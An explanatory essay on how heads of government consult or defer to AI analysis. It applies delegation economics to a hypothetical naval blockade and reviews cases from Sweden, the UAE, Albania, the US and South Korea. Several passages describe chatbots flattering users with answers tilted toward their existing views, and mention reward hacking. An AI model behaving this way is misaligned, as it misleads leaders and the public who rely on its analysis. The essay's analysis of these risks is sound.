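# Political incentives for national leaders to resist or embrace deference to AI analysis

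## What would it mean for a leader to defer to AI analysis?

Presidents and prime ministers base decisions about war, diplomacy and crises largely on analysis that other people prepare for them. Intelligence services report what foreign governments are doing, military staffs estimate what an operation would take, and advisers condense both into a few choices. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does part of that work. The CIA and its British counterpart MI6 were using it by 2024, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). Leaders can also ask a commercial chatbot directly. How much leaders will let AI analysis determine their decisions depends partly on how good the systems are and partly on politics, because a leader who follows an AI system's conclusion gives up some freedom to choose but may gain some protection if the choice turns out badly.

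A leader can use AI every day without deferring to it. Following one decision from start to finish helps show the difference.

### From raw reports to the leader's desk

Imagine that a hostile navy starts turning back merchant ships bound for an ally's main port, and that the US president has until the following evening to decide whether to send warships to escort them. (The American system makes a convenient example because its rules are public.)

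Raw intelligence arrives as satellite photographs, intercepted radio traffic and reports from human sources, far more than anyone could review. Software can translate and filter it. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, counts both among the tasks that suit AI well. But even filtering influences the analysis, because an intercept that the software ranks low may never reach an analyst.

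Analysts then work out what the material means, such as whether the navy is bluffing or has orders to shoot. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, and described plans for AI "coworkers" that would help analysts draft key judgments. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) also records Ellis's assurance that the tools would not do the analysts' thinking for them. That assurance seems slightly at odds with the plan, because the key judgments are an assessment's conclusions and the part a busy reader is most likely to read. The assessment will usually also include a forecast, such as a 30% chance that the blockading ships fire on an escorted convoy, and AI systems can now supply that number too.

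The Trump administration's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025) sets out how officials then develop options and bring them to the president. Policy Coordination Committees, where most members hold the rank of assistant secretary, develop options and analyses. A Deputies Committee checks that the issue is ready for decision. The cabinet-level Principals Committee draws up recommendations for the president, and if its voting members cannot agree, the matter goes to the full National Security Council, which the president chairs. At any of these stages, AI could propose a course of action nobody had thought of, estimate what each option would lead to, or recommend one. The director of national intelligence and the director of the CIA advise the Council but have no vote, so the people who supply the assessment do not formally choose the policy. A single AI system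 that assessed the blockade and then recommended the escorts would combine the two roles.

The president also hears from the intelligence agencies more directly, through the President's Daily Brief. According to ODNI, the office that coordinates the American intelligence agencies, its director selects what goes in the brief. *What is the PDB?* explains that the agencies have reshaped it over the years to suit each president, but a president may still not read it. FAS's *An Intimate Look at the President's Daily Brief (1970)* describes a memorandum in which Andrew Marshall told Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, that many people suspected the president never read the CIA's brief.

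Pfaff argues that AI matters most early in the analysis, when it shapes how analysts frame a problem and which options they construct. If the first AI-written summary describes the blockade as a test of American resolve rather than a dispute over customs inspections, escorts will seem like the natural response long before anyone recommends them. People can also politicise the analysis, bending it or its presentation to fit a policy or political interest, when they write the prompt or decide which output to pass on.

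### Consultation, deference and delegation

A leader *consults* AI by treating its analysis as one input to their own judgment. A leader *defers* by adopting the AI's conclusion because the AI reached it, even when their own judgment differs. *Delegation* goes further by giving a system the power to decide or act without case-by-case approval. *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) makes a similar distinction between automated defences, which might start a war by themselves, and decision-support systems, which give predictions or recommendations that a person may accept or reject. The danger or opportunity of deference arises with decision-support systems.

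Some writers use "delegation" more loosely. Martin, in *AI and expertise*, describes all intelligence work as a delegation of the leader's senses and sense-making. That is reasonable, since a president can't observe a foreign cabinet's meetings in person, but the president still makes the decision. Ordinary people seem to care about this difference. Participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) significantly more often refused to use any AI adviser when the AI would carry out an action than when it would only advise on the same task.

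The definitions are harder to apply when the president and the AI agree. If the president wanted to send the escorts all along and the AI recommends escorts, that is agreement rather than deference. But the AI may only be reflecting the president's own view, because chatbots tend to lean towards whatever the user already thinks. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,500 people said which way they were leaning on problems from 30 domains, and some then talked to an AI before making a final choice. The AI framed its advice in a way that disproportionately favoured the person's first inclination. The conversations still made choices less polarised on average, so the flattery did not simply harden people's views.

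Suppose the president never uses an AI system and reads only a two-page brief, which an AI wrote and a tired analyst approved. By the strict definition, this president does not defer to AI, because they believe the conclusion is the agency's. The analyst is the one who deferred, as Pfaff expects under time pressure or a heavy workload, when analysts may accept generated text uncritically. But the AI's conclusion still determined the outcome, and a definition based only on the leader's state of mind would miss that.

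The hardest case is a president who may overrule the AI at any time and never does. Here an old distinction from economics helps. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over what happens. Their model has a principal, who holds the formal right, and an agent, who proposes a project. Each may or may not manage to learn what the available projects are worth. Write *p* for the chance that the principal becomes informed and *q* for the chance that the agent does. An informed principal picks her own favourite project, worth *B* to her. An uninformed one approves whatever an informed agent suggests, which is worth on average a fraction *α* of *B*. Her expected payoff is

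*pB* + (1 − *p*)*qαB* − the cost of informing herself.

The agent gets his way with probability (1 − *p*)*q*, where *p* is the share of issues the president can master and *q* is the share the staff can. If the president can master one issue in five and the staff nine in ten, the staff get their way on 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of decisions, even though the president keeps the right to decide. Rubber-stamping is sensible for the president because choosing without understanding the issue would probably turn out worse than approving the proposal. In the model, overload and urgency both shift real authority to subordinates, and a crisis brings a lot of both.

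If an AI system takes the agent's place, good analysis raises *q*, while the sheer number of issues keeps *p* low. The fraction *α* then measures how well the system's ranking of outcomes matches the president's, and it could be well below one. For example, a system might rank options by the risk of escalation, when the president also cares about a treaty vote next month and an election next year.

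### A test for deference

The share of a leader's decisions that match the AI's recommendations is a poor measure of deference, because it includes cases where the leader agreed with the AI from the start. Two presidents could each make 40 decisions and match the AI's recommendation in 38 of them. The first initially disagreed with the AI ten times, came round to its view in eight of those cases, and overrode it (decided against its recommendation) in the other two. The second disagreed twice and overrode it both times. Both have a match rate of 95%, but the first deferred to the AI in 80% of disagreements and the second in none.

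So the test has to be how often a leader's decision changes when the AI's output differs from the view the leader held before seeing it. Experimenters routinely compare judgments before and after advice in this way. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants made a forecast, received numerical advice and forecast again. When the advice came from two AI sources, they kept roughly a third of the weight on their own first forecast, so someone who began at 30 and received 60 from both sources would end up at about 50. The experiment was small and used municipal forecasts, and a president must either send an escort or not, but it shows that deference comes in degrees.

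A leader can change their mind without deferring, however. If the AI's report mentions a satellite image that everyone had overlooked, and the president reconsiders after looking at it, the president has used new evidence to make their own judgment. How often leaders change their minds after reading AI analysis is therefore an upper limit on how often they defer to it. Praise for AI is even weaker evidence of deference. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss a donation with an AI, another person or nobody. Participants rated the AI advisers as more rational and trustworthy than the human ones, but donations did not differ between the groups.

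The other half of the test is how much overriding the AI would hurt the leader. A president who asks a chatbot in private and ignores the reply faces no consequences. The president is more exposed if ministers have seen the recommendation, a legislature can demand the record, and the escorts later come under fire. An AI recommendation that other people can see threatens a leader's *discretion*, the freedom to choose among options, and to change course, without having to justify departing from a fixed standard. It may become a *technocratic constraint*, a limit on the leader's choices that comes from expert analysis others can cite against the leader. A president who nearly always follows the AI when the penalty for overriding it is small probably trusts the system, but when the penalty is severe, a president may follow it just as often while thinking it wrong every time.

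Whether a leader defers is a separate question from whether deferring is wise. *Automation bias* is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's output despite knowing it is more reliable than the alternative. A leader can make both mistakes through *selective adherence*, following advice only when it agrees with what they already believe.

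### What the systems can do in December 2026

On ordinary questions about world events, AI forecasters now perform about as well as the best humans. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced in July that AI models had likely drawn level with its superforecasters, people with outstanding prediction records. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported the first AI victory in a seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, put a team of ten professionals ahead of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a gap well within chance and down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still beat every bot. De Neufville had judged language models unable to compete with the best humans on political questions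 a year earlier. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) now finds them close, and cites their solutions to important open problems in mathematics as one reason for the change of mind. Speed and price also matter to a government, and Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. Alexander also lists what remains uncertain, beginning with conditional forecasts. This is a large gap here because the president in the blockade needs to know how the risk of shooting changes *if* the escorts sail.

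### Two opposed predictions

One prediction is that AI will stay advisory because leaders hold the formal authority, value their discretion, and can't be made to give it up. On this view, better technology changes little, since poor advice was never the main obstacle. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that officials could already get better advice by listening to impartial experts, and suggests that decision-makers may follow only the AI advice they find intuitively appealing, even when the rest is correct. Professionals in other fields behave similarly. One professional interviewed for *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) called AI recommendations "just another piece of information". In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (2024), Chivvis and Kavanagh offered a group of experts a hypothetical AI assistant during an imagined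 Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The experts wanted to know how it worked and to weigh its proposals against the views of the people in the room. Leaders have explicitly refused to defer to AI where the stakes are highest. Erskine and Miller cite the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The rival prediction is that leaders who want all this will end up deferring anyway, possibly without ever deciding to. Staff use the system because it saves time, and soon there is no independent estimate to compare with it. The system is right often enough that leaders must explain each override, and after a failure any inquiry will find the rejected recommendation in the file. Blame avoidance, which means making choices that reduce one's blame if things go wrong, then favours following the system. Rivals who decide faster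 also leave less time to reconsider. Partly for that kind of reason, Erskine and Miller think AI will inevitably play a more direct role in decisions to go to war. They warn that leaders who remain formally in charge of nuclear weapons may end up merely endorsing outputs that they can neither understand nor audit. Chivvis and Kavanagh heard a similar concern at their own workshop, where one expert compared an AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table. They concluded that overconfidence in the system and lack of time could pull a whole group towards its view, and that a human in the loop might not be enough to keep the AI from "effectively running the show".

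## When does a leader gain by giving up the last word?

Economists have a theory of when a person with the right to make a decision should hand it to someone who knows more. They developed it mainly for managers and specialists in firms, but it also applies to a president and an adviser. It shows what a leader could gain from deference, politics aside.

In the blockade example, a president who has decided on an escort must also choose how many aircraft will cover it. The right number would deter the hostile navy without frightening it into shooting, but nobody knows what it is. Sending too many is as bad as sending too few, and large mistakes are much worse than small ones, so we can measure the president's loss as the squared difference between the number sent and the right number. The president's best guess is 30, with a typical error (a standard deviation) of 10. Deciding alone therefore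 gives an average loss of 10², or 100.

An air force general has studied the problem and can estimate the right number of aircraft with a typical error of only 4. But the general wants six more than the president would want on the same facts, perhaps because the general's own pilots would be at risk. If the president lets the general choose, the loss is 6² from the bias plus 4² from the error, or 36 + 16 = 52, about half the loss from deciding alone. With a bias of 9.5, the loss would be about 106, and the president would do better to keep control and guess.

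### Why not just ask the general?

The president could instead ask for the estimate, subtract six and keep the decision. If the general answered honestly, the loss would fall to 16. But a general who expects the president to subtract six will add six first, a president who expects that will subtract twelve, and soon the exact figure means nothing. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that in equilibrium the adviser reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and that the reports become more informative as the two people's preferences get closer.

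In this example, the general can credibly give only two reports. Suppose the general's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere from about 14 to 46 aircraft. If it is below 18, the general says a small force will do, and the president sends 16. If it is above 18, the general asks for a large force, and the president sends 32. The cutoff is 18 because a general with that estimate would like 24 aircraft, which is equally far from 16 and 32. A general whose estimate is 20 therefore gives the same report as one whose estimate is 45. The president's average loss is about 73, which is lower than from guessing but higher than from letting the general decide.

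Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that this ranking holds generally in such models. The person in charge does better to delegate than to ask for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to their own uncertainty. The losses for four levels of bias are:

| General's bias | President guesses | President hears the general, then decides | General decides |
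|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 36 | 20 |
| 6 | 100 | 73 | 52 |
| 8.5 | 100 | 100 | 88 |
| 9.5 | 100 | 100 | 106 |

In the third row, a general with a bias of 8.5 can't tell the president anything believable, yet the president should still let the general decide. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, explain that a conflict of interest distorts an adviser's reports far more than it would distort the same adviser's decisions if in charge.

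Delegating within limits can work better than delegating fully. If the president lets the general pick any number up to 40, the loss falls from 52 to about 43, because the cap blocks only the general's highest choices. Dessein found that keeping a veto, however, usually leaves the leader worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. A general who needs approval has to consider what the president will accept, which brings back the distorted reports.

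This is awkward for a president, who always has a veto. A manager can write a specialist's authority into a contract, but the president directs American foreign policy appointees and can dismiss them. A president can promise to follow the general, but the general knows that the president may change their mind at any time.

The theory does not settle the matter even for firms. In Deimen and Szalay (2017), the expert chooses what to study. An expert who will make the decision studies whatever serves their own interests, but one who has to persuade someone else may have reason to gather information useful to both. Asking for advice can then be better than delegating the decision.

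In Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof's laboratory experiment, a "worker" knew which of four situations held and a "manager" did not. In three situations, both wanted the same project. In the fourth, the manager's favourite paid the manager 120 and the worker 10, the worker's favourite paid the reverse, and a compromise paid each 80. Managers could make the decision themselves after hearing a message from the worker, or delegate it and rule some projects out. They imposed tighter limits when conflict was more likely, as the theory predicts, but the likelihood of conflict had no clear effect on whether they delegated. Managers often kept control. They did better from it than the simplest version of the theory implies, because workers nearly always told the truth when interests agreed and misled managers mainly when they didn't. A general advising a president probably behaves similarly, since the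 two want the same thing on many questions.

Leaders may also simply like making decisions. Dessein and Holden (2021) modelled organisations whose members value power for its own sake, and found that decision-hoarding was especially severe at the top.

### What the last word is worth

Aghion and Tirole's model gives a way to price what a leader surrenders. The right to decide only matters when the president and the staff both understand an issue and would choose differently. Otherwise the president would rubber-stamp the proposal anyway, or the staff would have none to make. In the earlier notation, with everyone's effort held fixed, keeping the right is worth

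*pq*(1 − *α*)*B*.

With the earlier figures for *p* and *q*, and a staff favourite worth 70% as much to the president as the president's own, an overloaded president gives up only about 5% of *B* (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.3) by letting the staff decide.

According to Aghion and Tirole, the president gets more initiative from the staff in return. People work harder to understand a problem when nobody can overrule them. Suppose the staff had mastered only 60% of issues. Delegation would then be worthwhile if it raised that figure to a little over 67%. Aghion and Tirole still expect people in charge to keep the decisions that matter most to them, and those on which they can't trust the agent. Decisions about war would usually meet the first condition and sometimes both.

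The initiative argument doesn't apply to AI. A general may stop putting effort into plans if the president keeps rejecting them, but overriding an AI system's analysis of one blockade won't make its analysis of the next one worse.

### An adviser that reports straight

Now suppose the president consults an AI system instead of the general, and it gives its best estimate whatever the president plans to do with it. Its typical error is also 4, and it overestimates by six aircraft because it learned from past operations that were larger than they needed to be. A president who knows this subtracts six and loses only 16. The correction keeps working because the system doesn't respond by adding six to its next estimate.

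In Dessein's argument, the leader delegates to the general because the general would slant any report. That reason doesn't apply to a machine whose reports aren't slanted. If the leader hears the machine's estimate and then decides, the loss is 16, compared with 52 if the leader adopts the estimate uncorrected. Better AI analysis is therefore, on its own, a reason for leaders to consult AI more, but not a reason to defer to it.

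One such argument is that presidents rarely stop at subtracting six. They remember a dinner with the other side's admiral, or a crisis 20 years ago that looked similar, and adjust again on a hunch. If those hunches add random error with a standard deviation of 6, they add 36 to the loss and bring it back to 52, the same as if the president had adopted the AI's number unchanged. So a president should defer when their own adjustments would add more variance than the square of the bias they remove. Deciding would bring a loss of 25 if the typical hunch error were 3, so the president should decide, but a loss of 80 if it were 8, so the president should defer. A president who can't tell good hunches from bad ones will also have trouble working out which case applies.

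A leader may also gain by deferring when time is short. Aghion and Tirole consider a superior who receives a proposal and can either approve it at once or study it while the time left to act runs down. Suppose each hour of study gives the president a 5% chance of understanding the options properly, and the escorts would be useful for the next 24 hours. Let *α* be the proposal's value as a share of the best option's. Waiting an hour loses an hour of the proposal's value, but gives a 5% chance of gaining the remaining share, 1 − *α*, for about 24 hours. The president should approve immediately if *α* is above 0.55. If the escorts would be useful for three days, the threshold rises to 0.78. The president can therefore be right to study one recommendation and immediately approve a similar one that would be useful for less time.

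A leader might also defer to commit themselves to a position when a rival expects them to back down, or to share the blame if the decision turns out badly. Both reasons depend on how other people react, and they could apply even when the leader would have made a better decision alone.

### Does AI report straight?

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda that they would pursue against their users' instructions, but that misalignment can still show in undesirable ways. For a president, the most familiar of these is probably sycophancy, which biases the system's answers towards the president's own view. The president could correct for a constant bias, but if it varies with the topic and the phrasing of the question, the president doesn't know how much to subtract. When the true bias typically lies 6 away from the one the president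 corrects for, the loss is 16 + 36 = 52, the same as with bad hunches. The errors would also tend to confirm what the president already believed, making the president more confident in the number than its accuracy justified.

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) applies the same branch of economics directly to AI. It classes unchecked AI output as close to cheap talk, the economists' term for messages that a sender gives up nothing to send. Its reasons for distrust include sycophancy and reward hacking (scoring well on the measure used in training without doing what the designers intended). It ranks claims that the user can verify as more trustworthy. Governments have an advantage here, because they can test AI in ways that a human adviser, such as a general, would not tolerate. Staff can put the same question to a system 20 times, hide the president's view each time, and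 compare the answers.

Such checks work best on numbers and do less to counter the early framing that Pfaff emphasised. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on Aghion and Tirole and on Dessein to argue that a system that shapes options this way can acquire real authority even though managers still sign off.

People can also reintroduce the bias that the system was supposed to remove. If the general's staff choose the system's assumptions, it will produce something close to the general's preferred number even if it calculates correctly. The president would then face the incentives that Crawford and Sobel described while believing that the system had removed them.

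A leader can defer to a system on some questions without trusting it completely. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves that a person who shares an agent's values will be willing to hand over *every* decision only if they defer entirely to its beliefs. If their values differ, the two must still be almost perfectly aligned. Deferring on one type of question requires much less trust, as in the general's case. The president could reasonably adopt the AI's figure for aircraft without letting it decide whether to send the escorts.

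### The price at home

So far the president has cared only about getting the number right. Now suppose that the AI's recommendation goes on file, and that a president who departs from it will face hearings and headlines. This political penalty is 25, in the same units as the policy loss. A president with good grounds to think the recommendation is off by *d* aircraft can expect to reduce the policy loss by *d*² by correcting it, so overriding it is worthwhile only if *d* is more than 5. A president who thinks it is off by 4 will send the recommended number anyway. If the penalty rises to 100, the president will tolerate an error of up to 10.

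One way to reduce that penalty is to leave no record of the disagreement. Malis (2024), in *Foreign Policy Appointments*, recounts how Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, called his memoranda "draft recommendations" and revised them to match whatever the president decided, so that historians would find no difference between his views and the president's. Chester Bowles, a senior State Department official under Kennedy, opposed the Bay of Pigs invasion in a memorandum, leaked it after the invasion failed, and later lost his post. An AI system that stores dated outputs would make McNamara's method harder to use and give officials who disagree with a leader more documents to leak.

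A filed estimate also takes away some useful vagueness. A president who never names a target can call 28 aircraft a strong response, but once a recommendation of 34 exists, 28 is six short. The estimate also makes changing course harder. If the right number typically moves by 5 between the decision and the day the convoy sails, a president who can't revise the plan loses another 25. Although the AI could produce a new estimate, the president may want to reverse for a reason that can't go into the system or the public explanation, such as a private message from the other side.

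Malis's model adds voters and a foreign adversary. A leader from a "Dove" or "Hawk" party chooses how hawkish and how loyal an adviser to appoint. The adversary then decides whether to provoke a crisis. If it does, the adviser, who knows whether fighting would serve the country, privately recommends fighting or conceding. The leader, whose own information is less reliable, makes the decision. The adviser can resign in protest, and the voters then decide whether to keep the leader. They want a moderate, who fights only when it is worthwhile, rather than an extremist, who always fights or always concedes, but they can't directly observe which type their leader is.

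A moderate leader in this model weighs an adviser much as the president weighed the general. If the leader's own reading is right 80% of the time, an unbiased adviser changes the decision in 20% of crises. If there is a one-in-five chance that the adviser is a hawk who always urges fighting, the decision changes in 26% of crises, because the leader will sometimes follow bad advice. Following that adviser no longer makes sense once the leader's reading is right more than about 83% of the time.

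The choice of adviser also affects the adversary and the voters. A hawkish adviser discourages provocation by making retaliation more likely, but the leader will sometimes fight when it would have been better not to. A Dove can also deter provocation by appointing an independent adviser who is willing to protest in public, because even an extreme Dove may fight to avoid the adviser's damaging resignation. But then moderate and extreme Doves behave alike, so voters can't tell them apart and the moderate loses the credit for being moderate. Malis concludes that, in general, appointments which help a leader abroad weaken the leader at home, and vice versa. An independent adviser helps with both only in a narrow range of conditions. A Dove who appoints a hawkish but loyal adviser can also strengthen deterrence while making it easier for voters to recognise a moderate, but the resulting decisions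 fit the situation less well.

Appointment records broadly fit the model. Between 1947 and 2024, Democratic presidents had a Republican defence secretary for 17 of their 37 years in office, while Republican presidents never appointed a Democrat in their 40 years. Across 58 countries from 1963 to 2021, the defence minister was independent of any party in 19% of years under a Dove leader and 6% of years under a Hawk. Both percentages were lower when the leader faced re-election within two years. Malis presents these patterns as descriptive, and coalition bargaining could account for some of them. The model's explanation is that voters give a leader less credit for a moderate decision when they think an independent adviser was behind it.

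Malis doesn't discuss AI, but a leader who openly ties decisions to an AI system would resemble a Dove with an independent adviser. An adversary that expected the system to recommend retaliation would have more reason to hold back, provided it believed the leader would still want to follow the recommendation when the time came. Voters, however, would learn less from an AI system's published output than from a defence secretary's resignation. A secretary who resigns gives up a job and any influence over later decisions. Publishing an AI system's output involves no such sacrifice, so it would show that the leader disagreed on this occasion but reveal little about whether the leader listens to experts in general. A president approaching re-election would also still have a reason to play down the AI's part in a decision that went well and, if voters divide blame the way they divide credit, to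 emphasise it after one that didn't.

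## How have heads of government used AI so far?

Leaders have reasons to play down AI's part in their decisions, and most have said nothing about it. The public record since mid-2025 is short. One prime minister told an interviewer how he uses AI, one president published a chatbot's answer, another refused to discuss the subject, and two governments gave AI systems official posts.

### Second opinions in Sweden

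In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens Industri* that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot LeChat for a second opinion. In *Sweden's prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?*, Min reports that Kristersson said his questions included what others had done and whether his government should think the complete opposite.

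Critics replied that Swedes had elected Kristersson, not ChatGPT. Technology experts worried that he might base decisions on false information, and that state secrets could reach American servers and become training data. His press secretary said he put nothing security-sensitive into the chatbots and used them "more as a sounding board".

By this account, Kristersson was consulting AI. Asking a chatbot for the opposite view is also better than asking it whether one is right, because it makes the chatbot argue against the user. But he named no decision that an answer had changed, so we can't tell from his remarks whether he ever deferred to it. Critics still objected to him consulting software the way prime ministers consult advisers every day.

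### An AI adviser and an AI minister

Two governments have embraced AI much more openly. In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026. It would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state-owned companies. Its advisory role is permanent, but ministers still make the decisions. The cabinet deliberates in private and the country has no opposition parties, so outsiders can't tell whether the system has ever changed a minister's mind.

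Albania went further, at least on paper. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama named an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement. Diella had until then been an assistant on the government's services website. Rama promised to rid tenders of corruption by handing decisions on them to Diella in stages. That would be delegation, because the system would choose who wins a contract. But the decree behind the appointment made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so he kept formal authority.

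The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional and disrupted the session at which Diella addressed parliament by video. In October Rama told an audience in Berlin that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 children, meaning AI assistants for his party's members of parliament. In December a court put the head of the state agency that developed Diella under house arrest as part of an investigation into rigged tenders.

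Rama probably made the appointment because many Albanians suspect officials of steering contracts to their friends, and an AI minister seems to avoid that problem. But the system can only be as impartial as the people who run it, and they work for the government. Procurement is easier to delegate than a crisis because tenders have written criteria and recur, so auditors can compare the system's choices with the results.

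### Trump's questions to Grok

Reporters aboard Air Force One asked President Donald Trump about AI in September 2026. According to *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (Han, 2026), Trump said he used it and, when they asked how, replied, "Well, I don't want to tell you that."

*What Trump Has Built*, a *Time* profile (Cortellessa, 2026), cites an official who was present when Trump spent hours questioning Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, during a private meeting with Musk in the Oval Office in December 2025. Trump asked about his presidency and legacy, and about how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to the official, Grok described Maduro as a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator whose fall many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. Trump ordered the capture the following month, and people celebrated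 in the streets. Officials said he came away thinking Grok was "ingenious".

TIME's report that Trump asked Grok about the reaction to Maduro's capture relies on anonymous officials. Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026) notes that the magazine printed no response from the White House, Musk or xAI, and the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026) says no public record of the conversation exists.

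Euronews (2026) asked in a headline whether Trump had ordered the operation on Grok's advice. The account does not establish that he did. Grok supplied a forecast, and the official did not describe it as recommending anything. Trump was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats, and nobody has said what he intended to do about Maduro before he asked Grok. A reassuring forecast may have swayed him if he was undecided, but he lost nothing by hearing it if he had already made up his mind.

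The forecast was also easy. Maduro was widely known to be unpopular, and a regional specialist would probably have given the same answer. Predicting who would govern Venezuela afterwards, or whether the army would fight, would have been harder. The chatbot's owner was in the room too, which makes the episode a poor test of the chatbot's independence as an adviser.

### "I asked Gemini"

The best-documented case comes from South Korea, where the timing of each step is public. Since January 2026, President Lee Jae Myung had wanted the heads of the country's investigative agencies to attend cabinet meetings. They had customarily stayed away because they might have to investigate the president or ministers. On 20 October the first head of the new Serious Crimes Investigation Agency attended, and the opposition objected that this would damage the agency's independence.

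The next day Lee posted an answer from Google's chatbot on X under the heading "I asked Gemini". According to the answer, the objection contradicted the Government Organization Act, which places the agencies under the president's authority (Yi, 2026, *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics*). Lim (2026) adds in *Stop saying these things about AI*, a *Korea Herald* column, that the answer called the objection sophistry and predicted that investigators kept out of the room would be accountable to nobody. Lim knew of no earlier head of state who had cited a chatbot to defend a government decision.

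Opposition politicians then asked the same chatbot their own questions. Kim Jae-won, a senior member of the People Power Party, asked whether attendance could undermine confidence in the investigators' neutrality, and the chatbot answered that it could create that perception. Yoon Sang-hyun told a parliamentary audit that Gemini had called regular attendance inappropriate. Na Kyung-won published a similar answer and accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". Others changed the subject to Lee's corruption trials, which the courts had halted when he took office. The People Power Party's leader, Jang Dong-hyeok, reported that Gemini had said the trials should of course resume. Lee Jun-seok, a former leader of a smaller party, asked why the country should not simply replace the president with Gemini.

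Lee answered on 22 October that he had cited Gemini to show that the criticism got basic facts and logic wrong, and that he had not needed it to find the answer. His press secretary, Sung Ki-hong, said Lee had only checked the law and had not asked AI how to govern. According to Park (2026) in the newspaper *Segye Ilbo*, Sung added that Lee already believed the argument and had made it publicly at a cabinet meeting on 13 October.

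This defence is convincing against the charge of deference. Lee held his view for months, argued for it in public, acted on it, and only then consulted Gemini, so the answer can't have changed the decision. But that order of events also makes it hard to call this consultation, since Lee was borrowing authority for a decision he had already taken. Sung's description of a legal fact-check doesn't quite fit, because it covers whether the agencies come under the president but not whether the critics were guilty of sophistry, which isn't a matter of legal fact.

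Lim points out that South Korea has ministries that interpret statutes and plenty of constitutional scholars. But a ministry works for the president, so its support would have impressed few of President Lee's opponents. Gemini, by contrast, belongs to a foreign company with no obvious stake in who attends a Korean cabinet meeting, and anyone can repeat the question. Lee's opponents then put their own questions to Gemini and cited its answers about his trials. He was badly placed to object because he had already treated it as an authority on the cabinet. A leader who cites a public chatbot gives everyone else the same source to cite, and it can become a technocratic constraint on the leader within a day. The Emirati cabinet's system carries less of this risk because critics of the government can't put their own questions to it.

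### How to make a chatbot agree

The Korean answers conflict less than they seem to. Lee mainly asked whether the president has authority over the agencies, while Kim asked whether people would still trust the investigators. The president could have the legal right to invite them and still be unwise to use it. A politician largely determines the answer by choosing which question to ask, even if the chatbot answers both correctly.

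A user can also ask a leading question, such as "Is it sophistry to claim that agencies under the president's authority must stay away from cabinet?" Lim notes that developers tune these systems to satisfy the user, so the systems tend to agree unless the user pushes them to object. Finally, a user can ask again. Han cites the researchers Danaé Metaxa and Alex Engler, who observed that chatbots can give different responses to identical questions, and switching to another company's model adds more variety.

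An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters to someone reading a published answer. Suppose a chatbot asked a neutral question supports the president 80% of the time when the law is on the president's side and 30% of the time when it isn't. A reader who starts out thinking the two equally likely should be 73% confident that the law is on the president's side after seeing one supportive answer. But if the president could have asked five times and published the most favorable answer, the reader learns very little from it, because even with the law against the president, the chance of at least one supportive answer in five independent tries is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

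| How the president got the answer | Chance of support if the president is right | Chance of support if the president is wrong | Reader's confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neutral question | 80% | 30% | 73% |
| Best of five neutral questions | over 99% | 83% | 55% |
| One leading question | 97% | 90% | 52% |

A model's repeated answers to the same question resemble each other, so five attempts would be worth somewhat less than five independent ones. But readers can't see how many times a president asked, so they have to allow for the possibility of repeated attempts. An honest president who asked once therefore gets little more credit than one who kept asking until the model gave the desired answer.

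Leaders sought out intelligence assessments they liked long before chatbots existed. But getting a second estimate from another agency takes days, and the officials who wrote the first one know that the leader didn't like it. A leader can consult a second chatbot in a minute without anyone finding out.

A president who asks an AI five times knows it, but one who asks a leading question may not realise that it is leading. In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, an essay in *Time*, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns that AI may amplify leaders' biases by returning their own assumptions to them with the authority of objective analysis. On this view, the leader is the person most likely to be misled by the AI's answer. Lee's opponents saw at once that the answer suited him, and they had every reason to check it. A president alone with a chatbot has no opponent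 to challenge the answer, and may become more confident because it repeats what the president already assumed.

The sycophancy experiment described earlier suggests that such flattery does not necessarily harden people's views. But its participants had no public position to protect, so the result may not apply to Lee, who had been defending his since January.

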